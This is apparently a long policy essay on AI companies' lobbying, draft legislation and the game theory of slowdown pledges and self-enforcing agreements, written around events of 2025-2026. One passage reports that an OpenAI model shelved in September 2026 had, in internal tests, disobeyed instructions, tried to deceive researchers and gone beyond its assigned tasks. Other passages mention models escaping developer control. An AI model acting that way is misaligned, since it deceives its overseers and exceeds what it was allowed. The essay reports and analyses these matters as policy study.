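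OpenAI's request on SB 53 fits the complaint about overlapping laws better. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the US government. Accepting the EU code as compliance would avoid duplication without necessarily lowering standards, but a voluntary federal agreement could lower them because a company could negotiate the terms or withdraw.

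Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the RAISE Act in June 2025 for unclear definitions and for large fines that he thought could endanger smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that it did not cover small companies. Anthropic may have been concerned about start-ups that might grow large enough for the law to cover them, or about being fined itself. Before signing the law, Hochul negotiated the maximum fine for a first violation down from $10 million to $1 million. Amodei now lists RAISE, SB 53 and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass.

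Companies differed most over pre-emption, which is when federal law overrides state law. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government protect companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperated with it. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have ended duplication by blocking those laws without adding any federal safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in the New York Times. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

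### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic said the draft represented proposals it had been making since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). The draft differed from the company's public proposals in several ways.

| Subject | Anthropic's public position | The draft bill |
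|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private bodies that certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| Blocking a model | The government can block models that pose unacceptable risks | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court that a large and imminent risk exists |
| State laws | Congress should override them only if it passes a very strong federal standard | Overrides California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier AI |
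| Tightening the rules later | Prepare to respond more quickly as new dangers appear | The Commerce Department can never set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

The court could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk. The developers they examined could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

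*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluation and override much the same state laws, but the FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI points out that without such standards, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model in use. Calvin adds that the draft would also restrict state courts, which could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. Hashim does approve of the draft's provisions on company security, models that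 escape containment and AI systems that do AI research.

Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. The court process and the ban on new standards, which would keep a mild rule from being tightened, both fit that explanation, but it is incomplete. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the blocking power would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. The draft would therefore not have prevented the June directive. Fear of federal officials also does not explain why the bill would stop states from suspending a model, or why Anthropic would accept evaluators that its rivals could choose for their leniency.

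Cimino defended the draft as a translation of Anthropic's ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices, and said that it did not include everything the company wanted. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit regulation, in which case a bill would need pre-emption to pass at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that the bill a company circulates is the one it is asking for, and that if Anthropic started with weak terms, it could expect to end up with weaker ones. Mowshowitz would let the government take a model offline first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents may be impossible to undo.

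After the criticism, Cimino called the pre-emption wording "not precise enough" and promised to change it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In November, Amodei then set out a tougher position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, set a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and create powers to pace the frontier. He also wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he does not want obeying the law to shield a company from lawsuits. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

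The November principles would restrain Anthropic much more than the October draft, but unlike the draft, they are not a legal text. The draft's pre-emption clause shows how far a legal text can differ from stated principles, since Cimino said that Anthropic had long wanted any override of state law to be narrow. A revised bill would be better evidence than the principles of what Anthropic will accept.

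### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal lobbying by AI companies reached record levels in 2026. In the first half of the year, OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, in line with previous years. These figures are from the Financial Times, via the Norwegian technology site Digi.no. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in that quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, and about $37 million since the start of 2024.

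Election spending is larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave political groups more than $180 million before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

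The two main networks supported different policies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in OpenAI financed Leading the Future, the larger network. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the super PACs that they and Andreessen Horowitz back have tried to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. Public First, which supports tighter regulation, was set up to counter Leading the Future. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money was not spent on elections.

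Together the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act as a New York state legislator. Bores lost in June. The spending on both sides of his campaign shows that the industry was divided over regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but the money behind Public First is an exception.

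Even so, the networks avoided most close races in the general election, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, and that its latest filings showed $34 million left. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost.

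Callander's theory helps explain this caution. An interest group's power depends on its money, how many votes it can deliver, where those votes are and how much the public sympathises with it. AI companies have plenty of money but little public sympathy. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres near them. A candidate may gain less from an AI company's money than they lose if voters find out about it.

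Companies also influence policy without paying for campaigns. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). In 15 of the interviews, experts described companies influencing which issues policymakers consider; direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking strict ones. The study reports what a small group of experts believed before the political fights of 2025 and 2026, and does not measure how much influence companies had.

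### Which explanation fits the record

The lobbying record gives little support to the theory that leading developers want strict rules to keep out small competitors. Most of them opposed SB 1047, but that bill exempted cheaper models, so a company that wanted to shut out start-ups would have had no reason to support it. A bill that imposed heavy duties on small companies would be a better test, but the table includes none.

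A simple wish to avoid costs explains much more. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which included penalties and audits. OpenAI and Anthropic later supported a milder version of the RAISE Act that mainly required them to publish and report. Large developers were already publishing safety policies by then, so the new duties added relatively little to what they already did. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 and the October draft follow the same pattern, since they would have weakened enforcement against Anthropic as well as its rivals.

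Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban on state laws is harder to explain by cost alone, as is its support for Public First, which helped set it against Leading the Future and that group's investors. Both positions fit a company that wants rules to restrain the whole industry. The October draft does not, because such a company would want audits its rivals could not evade. Anthropic may want to end the race but, when drafting, worry more about what the government could do to Anthropic.

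Companies may also be accepting mild rules to avoid strict ones. Hashim notes that stronger state laws were on the way when Anthropic circulated its draft, and warns that passing the draft could close off tougher legislation. If so, developers should become more willing to accept federal rules as state legislatures and the public become more hostile. That happened in 2026, but the models also became more dangerous that year, which would also make a company that feared them more willing to accept rules.

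Spending totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Companies must disclose which bills and issues they lobbied on, but not whether they supported or opposed them. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in the first half of 2026, which shows how much Anthropic thought was at stake, but not what it lobbied for. Some of the campaign money is also hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. A company may also not share the aims of an executive or investor who donates.

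Draft legislation is more informative because it shows which clauses a company chose when it could write them itself. But the public has seen Anthropic's draft only because somebody leaked it. OpenAI, Meta and Google may have sent lawmakers weaker or stronger drafts that were never published, so the record is most detailed, and perhaps most damaging, for Anthropic.

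## Why a promise to slow down may not be believed

A developer can promise to slow down on its own, without waiting for Congress. Anthropic made a limited promise of this kind in November 2026. Whether anyone should rely on such a promise depends on what might lead the company to break it. Inspections do little to stop a company from breaking its promise openly, and fines don't work unless someone notices the breach.

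### Temptation now and temptation later

In the simplest case, *immediate temptation*, breaking the promise benefits a firm from the first day. This happens in the basic game between A and B, where a firm whose rival holds back gets 5 by racing and 3 by keeping its word. A developer that promises to halt training today, with its chips idle and its next training run ready to start, is in the same position.

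*Time inconsistency* is harder to spot because the promise is sincere. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government's best plan when it makes an announcement can stop being the best when it is time to act, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government does not want houses built on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. But people expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the government then pays for the defences.

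Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer promises to halt whenever a model fails its safety tests. The promise attracts staff and customers worth 15 to the developer. The developer sees a one in four chance that it will ever have to halt, in which case it would lose 40 in competitive position but avoid 10 of danger, a net loss of 30. The expected loss is a quarter of that, or 7.5, so the promise is worth 7.5 overall and the developer means it. But when a model does fail, the developer already has the 15, and halting would leave it 30 worse off than carrying on. (Some staff might leave if it broke its word, which is one reason companies keep promises.) Staff and customers who foresee that the developer would carry on will not believe the promise, so the developer never gets the 15. It would therefore give up as much as 7.5 for an arrangement that forced it to halt.

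A developer also tends to give up more by halting as the prize gets closer. Early in the race it might give up only 8, less than the 10 of danger it avoids, so it would halt even without a promise. The promise matters only later, when halting means giving up 40.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fits this pattern up to a point. In the first version, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that general promise in February 2026, when a pause would have hurt the company far more. But a pause may also have become more useful by then. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

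### When one firm pulls ahead

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare them both the losses of war. One of his answers was *shifting power*. A declining state may attack now because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, and its rising rival cannot credibly promise to be generous once strong.

The same can happen to two developers. Suppose a market will be worth 100 next year. If A and B race today, they waste 20 and each expects 40. If they wait, A's research will go better than B's, and next year A could get 75 by racing. A will then insist on at least 75, leaving B no more than 25, so B prefers to race now. A would promise B 45 to wait, since the remaining 55 is better than 40, but next year A would have no reason to settle for 55. Both therefore race now and expect 40 each, although neither has lied or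 hidden anything.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargains to break down. In the example, the agreement can survive if A expects no more than 60 from racing next year, because that leaves B at least the 40 it would have got by racing today.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei observes that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If AI speeds up AI research, so that each new model helps to build the next, a lead of a few months could grow quickly, and a lab that was behind and had agreed to wait might have nothing left to bargain with. A limit on using AI to improve AI would slow that growth, but a limit on releases would not, because a company can use a model in its own research without selling it.

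### Progress that outsiders cannot see

*Hidden action* is a problem when nobody else can check whether a company is keeping its promise. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its safety measures caught up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Any customer can check the release pause, but only people inside the company can check the internal delay, which probably matters more to its rivals.

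Suspicion can destroy an agreement that both firms are keeping. In the earlier stag hunt, where a disaster would cost each firm 250, going slowly was worthwhile only if a firm thought its rival at least 57 per cent likely to do the same. If B cannot check what A is doing and thinks there is an even chance that A is secretly training, B expects to do better by racing, even if A has kept the agreement.

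### Pressure inside the company

Investors, managers and staff may make it difficult for a chief executive to keep a promise. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 and dipped below their offer price of $83 that month. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times linked the modesty of Anthropic's new limits to pressure from investors to keep releasing models. OpenAI has postponed its share offering beyond 2026 while it continues its safety work, ABC News reported, but its existing investors still expect a return.

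Companies have also spent enormous sums on data centres. Money already spent should not affect whether they halt, since halting will not recover it, but future bills should. Suppose a company must pay 10 a month for chips and electricity under contracts it cannot cancel. A six-month halt would waste 60 if the chips stood idle, but much less if the company could use them to serve customers or do safety research. Managers may also continue simply because they do not want to admit that they spent too early.

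Staff can push a company to keep its promise. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had 170 million views (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*), and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Amodei published his first essay on pacing later that week. A company that depends on a few hundred researchers has reason to fear losing them if it breaks a safety promise, although many of them own shares and would gain if the company won the race.

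### What makes a pledge informative

A pledge is evidence of restraint only if a company that intended to race would be less likely to make it. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A will go slowly. If every firm makes the pledge, sincere or not, B learns nothing from A's pledge. If all the sincere firms and half the insincere ones make it, B's estimate rises to 67 per cent. If only a tenth of the insincere ones do, it rises to 91 per cent. In the stag hunt with a threshold of 57 per cent, either increase would persuade B to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma neither would, because B would race whatever it expected A to do.

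A pledge to slow down discourages insincere firms from making it only if they would lose more by it than sincere firms would. A pledge that involves a real delay can do this, because a firm set on winning loses more by waiting. But both kinds of firm lose almost nothing by issuing a statement of support.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell how much a developer has given up to make a pledge. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have thought the delay made the company safer, or may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. If they did welcome the delay, it was weaker evidence that Anthropic had made a sacrifice, but it was also an easier promise to keep.

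Whether rivals believe a pledge depends as much on its conditions as on what the company gives up. Rivals can check whether a company has released a model by a certain date, but not what its managers believe. In his November essay Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but Anthropic alone would decide whether the condition had been met. The delay to its next model has a similar condition. Anthropic will extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

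It also matters who can cancel the pledge, because one that the company can cancel alone will last only as long as the company wants it to. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer departs from its published safety framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with reasons within 30 days. It can therefore avoid a fine by changing the framework before doing something the old version ruled out.

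### Acting alone, on a condition or together

A *unilateral* pledge applies whatever other companies do. A *conditional* pledge applies only if others do something, such as halting their own training. In a *joint* pledge, two or more companies commit to one another at the same time.

Unilateral pledges are the easiest to make, but they can let rivals get ahead. Conditional pledges avoid this, but if A promises to stop once B has stopped, and B promises to stop once A has, both can race for ever without breaking their word. A joint pledge solves this by giving everyone the same starting date, but somebody has to negotiate it. The White House Accord is the nearest thing American developers have to a joint pledge, and it sets no limit on speed.

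Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a middle option in which a company would stop its work on capabilities, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody followed. Irving was replying to Scott Alexander's *Against SURA*, which opposes the proposal that a company should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Irving also doubts that companies would find a conditional promise easier than a pause, because keeping the promise would require managers to act on ambiguous evidence about how rivals were behaving and would react, which companies seldom do.

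A trial pause can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. If the payoffs in the basic game are monthly, a year of mutual racing gives each firm 12. If A pauses for the first month while B races, A gets 0 that month. If B then joins the pause and both keep to it, A gets 3 in each of the other 11 months, or 33 in total. If B keeps racing, A resumes racing and gets 11. The trial is worthwhile for A if the chance that B will join is greater than 1 in 22.

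That estimate assumes that A can make up the lost ground. If the missed month left A with only 0.5 a month for as long as B raced, the chance that B would follow would have to be about 24 per cent. The estimate also assumes that a joint pause would last, although each firm could still gain by breaking it.

Amodei relies on a different way of spreading unilateral pledges. Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is possible, and competitors then adopt it to avoid losing recruits, customers or good publicity. He writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies take much more interest in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. This "race to the top" suits practices that recruits like and that barely slow a company down. A long halt to training would be harder to spread this way, because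 a competitor that refused to copy it would gain ground.

### What the companies have promised

The companies made the pledges in the table to the public at large. None is a contract with a rival.

| Pledge | What the company promised | What happens if it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety framework, April 2025 | Safeguards before it releases highly capable models, though it may adjust them if a rival releases a risky system | The framework sets no penalty |
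| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 | To delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot show that the risk is contained | The policy sets no penalty |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | To let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic | The evaluators can publish what they find |
| Altman's reply, September 2026 | To do the same at OpenAI | He named no consequence |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | To wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | The essay sets no penalty |

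A clause in the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI alone decides whether the adjustment passes that check. The check may also be too easy to pass, because once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little to the total risk. Tan's cancellation effect rests on much the same reasoning. If every developer had such a clause, they could all lower their requirements to match those of the least careful one.

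Anthropic's revised policy promises a delay rather than a halt, and only while the company has a significant lead. The leading American labs are so close together that this condition might never be met. If it were, the promise would face the problem of shifting power, because Anthropic would have to keep it just when its rivals were least able to respond.

### The September essay and the replies

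In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei set out a three-step plan. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei said the steps could overlap and some might be much harder than others.

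Anthropic promised only the first step, which does not slow anything down by itself but is still useful because it deals with hidden action. Amodei calls it the key to verifying any later promise about pace. The other two steps are proposals for what companies and governments should do together, so Anthropic would not break its promise if they never happened.

Sam Altman replied within a day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", called the evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too. OpenAI acted on that promise within about two months by signing agreements with outside assessors. But Altman did not say how much OpenAI would slow down, or when.

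Elon Musk's response to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown was only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the call, but more cautiously than Altman and Musk, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026). A company could agree in this way and race at full speed the next day without contradicting itself, because it has not pledged to slow down. Such agreement may still offer a little reassurance if the race is a stag hunt, in which each company would prefer to slow down if it expected the others to do the same.

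### Fourteen days

Amodei's November essay contained the first actual limit on pace. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

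The more each new model speeds up research, the more a company slows its progress by waiting to use it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days and each one doubles the speed of its research. If its researchers wait 14 days before using each model, they work at half speed for 14 days and at full speed for 76, so they do about 8 per cent less in each cycle. A 60-day wait would reduce their progress by a third, and a 90-day wait by half.

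In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Häggström (2026) calculates that the waits would total only 84 days if six more generations of models separate us from AI that nobody can stop. His main objection is that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if competitors do. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

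The gap between 14 days and 60 is about what the race models would predict. A company that would accept a long wait if everyone had to observe it will choose a shorter one for itself. The gap therefore does not show that Amodei is insincere, but it does suggest that Anthropic thinks it can slow down only a little if others do not.

Anthropic describes its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Parekh, so it could end the 14-day waiting period without breaking a promise. It also decides which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as aiming at new capabilities. The waiting period begins when training ends, so the wording does not clearly prevent researchers from using a nearly finished version before then. Rivals could not check whether this happened, though the evaluators inside the company could.

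Anthropic also postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Parekh adds that they include several of the senior people who led its work on capabilities. Moving them is a more convincing commitment than the essay, because a company that has reassigned its best engineers cannot return to full speed immediately, though Anthropic can still move them back.

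Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, welcomes the measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but thinks they fall far short. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has a mixed record of doing the right thing when that hurts the company.

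### "Agree not to build it"

David Sacks thinks the companies could slow down without anybody's help. On 13 September, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported his answer to Amodei and Altman. He wrote that they were the frontier and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, a Chinese summary of an interview with Sacks, reports that he called the frontier a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that safety was a company's basic duty and not something to trade for legal favours.

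Sacks is right that no law forces either company to train its next model. Altman conceded this when he said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Others share Sacks's suspicion. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow AI development. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine. He said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

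The companies answer, as their employees did in *Pacing the Frontier*, that a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Basic game theory supports them, because two firms are enough for a prisoner's dilemma, even though a duopoly makes an agreement easier to negotiate. Sacks also wants the two companies to agree rather than act alone, but he would deny them the legal protection they say they need to make an agreement. Product liability does not replace an agreement either, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

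Still, companies can choose to accept some competitive disadvantage. The pressure to compete is a poor excuse for refusing a delay of a few weeks, though a much better one for refusing to stop for years.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

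OpenAI did this without a law, an agreement or any assurance that its competitors would wait. Its decision is better evidence that a leading developer can hold back alone than any essay is. It was also a real sacrifice, because OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

But this was one of the easier cases. OpenAI already had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Releasing a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would also have harmed OpenAI's own customers and reputation, so even a company that cared only about profit might have shelved it. And the gap was short, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

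Cancelling the release also did not require OpenAI to halt development, since it could go on training other models and learn from the failed one. The decision shows that a company can delay a defective product by a month or so, but the race models concern a company that holds back a model it could safely sell, or stops training altogether, because of a danger that everyone shares.

Anthropic's six-week delay comes closer to that. It applies to training, and Amodei said no safety incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it. Anthropic used part of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which presumably benefits the company whatever its rivals do. A harder test will come in January if Anthropic is still not satisfied with its progress and a competitor has just released a better model.

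## Whether the threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement

AI developers deal with one another repeatedly, so they can punish a broken promise without a government's help. If developer A breaks a slowdown agreement this month, developer B can stop holding back next month, and A may keep its word to avoid that. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party finds it worthwhile to keep it without an outside enforcer. Price-fixing cartels, which economists have studied for decades, depend on such agreements because no court will enforce their promises.

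### How patient the firms must be

Suppose A and B play the basic game every month. Both agree to hold back, and each threatens to race for ever if the other cheats. A gets 3 a month while both keep the agreement. If A cheats, it gets 5 in the first month and 1 in every later month, because B races too from then on.

A's choice depends on its *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff received a period later. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next month is worth 0.9 today, and the same payoff a month later is worth 0.81. A payoff of 1 every month for ever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ). A therefore keeps the agreement if

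3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

B can't retaliate against a breach it hasn't noticed. If A can race for k months before B responds, A gets 5 in each of those months, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. The discount factor must then be at least about 0.84 if the delay is four months, and about 0.94 if it is a year.

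Ordinary impatience would rarely break the agreement. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has a monthly discount factor of about 0.99, which would sustain the agreement even if breaches went unseen for seven years. But the discount factor must also allow for the chance that the race will end. If A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each month that somebody else will settle the race, whatever A does, its discount factor falls to about 0.94, and the agreement survives only if breaches go unseen for no more than 11 months. If the chance is 25 per cent, the limit is two months. Threats of retaliation are therefore less effective against developers who expect the race to end soon.

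An agreement with a known end date is even harder to sustain. Neither firm would hold back in the last month, because no punishment could follow. Since that would happen anyway, neither firm could use it as a threat in the month before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so the agreement would fail from the start.

### When cheating can win the race

So far a cheat has gained only 2 a month. An AI developer might instead win the whole race while its rival was still holding back. Suppose one month of cheating has a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize V, which ends the contest, and δ is 0.9. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Cheating brings 5 immediately, an average of 0.1V from the prize and, in the 90 per cent of cases where A does not win, 9 from later months of mutual racing:

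5 + 0.1V + 0.9 × 9 = 13.1 + 0.1V

Restraint holds only if V is at most 169. If B takes two months to respond, A has two chances to win, and the limit falls to about 79.

The threat of retaliation can't sustain the agreement here because B can only threaten to stop holding back in future. That matters to A while the two are still competing, but once A has won, it no longer needs B's restraint. A harsher threat doesn't help if A wins before B can carry it out.

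Greater patience does little to sustain the agreement, because a patient firm also puts a higher value on a lasting victory. Suppose the prize is a monthly income that never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement holds if that income is at most 16.9. As the discount factor approaches 1, the limit rises only to 21, seven times what A earns under the agreement, so no amount of patience is enough if the prize is larger than that.

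The agreement is much safer when a month of cheating is unlikely to decide the race. If the chance of winning were 1 per cent instead of 10, the agreement would hold for V as high as 1,609. The threat of retaliation is therefore most useful early in a race, before any firm is close to a decisive lead.

### Suspicion and false alarms

Cartel members are often unsure whether anyone has cheated. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats collusion mainly as a problem of detecting secret price cuts. Suppose a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each discount. A seller that offers discounts to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being caught, and one that offers them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. The same arithmetic applies to a secret training run. If 300 employees know about it and each is independently 1 per cent likely to reveal it, there is a 95 per cent chance that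 it comes out.

Stigler argued that a cartel that cannot easily detect cheating must set its prices only a little above the competitive level, so that members have less to gain by cheating. Developers could likewise agree on a milder slowdown. Suppose half the full slowdown gives each firm 2 instead of 3, and gives a firm that races alone 2.5 instead of 5. The benefit over mutual racing falls by half, from 2 to 1, but the temptation to cheat falls by three-quarters, from 2 to 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a four-month delay, the firms could sustain the half slowdown but not the full one. If the benefit is proportional to the size of the slowdown and the temptation is proportional to the square of that size, they can sustain up to 69 per cent of the full slowdown.

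Stigler thought fixing market shares was probably the best defence against secret price cuts, because a firm gains nothing by cutting its price if it can't take customers from its rivals. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is Gan's case in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, so that none can get ahead.

Firms may even have to punish each other when nobody has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that see the market price but not what their rivals produce. A low price could result from overproduction or weak demand. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger, all firms stop restricting output for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. They know that weak demand caused the low price, because nobody had a reason to cheat. But they still have to carry out the punishment, because a firm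 that expected to be excused would cheat.

Developers would face the same problem if a rival's new model were much better than expected, since the improvement could come from secret training or a good idea. In the next example, the discount factor is 0.9, a breach sets off an alarm 60 per cent of the time, and the firms race for a set number of months after each alarm.

| How often a false alarm occurs | Shortest punishment that deters cheating | Share of months spent racing | Average monthly payoff |
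|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 months | 0% | 3.0 |
| In 10% of months | 4 months | 29% | 2.4 |
| In 20% of months | 8 months | 62% | 1.8 |
| In 25% of months | None is long enough | 100% | 1.0 |

False alarms set off unnecessary punishments. They also make the agreement less valuable, so punishments have to be longer to deter cheating. In a price war, sellers lose money but customers pay less, but when AI developers retaliate by racing, they put everyone in more danger. When they slow down again, they can't unlearn what they discovered.

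### Booms, numbers and unequal firms

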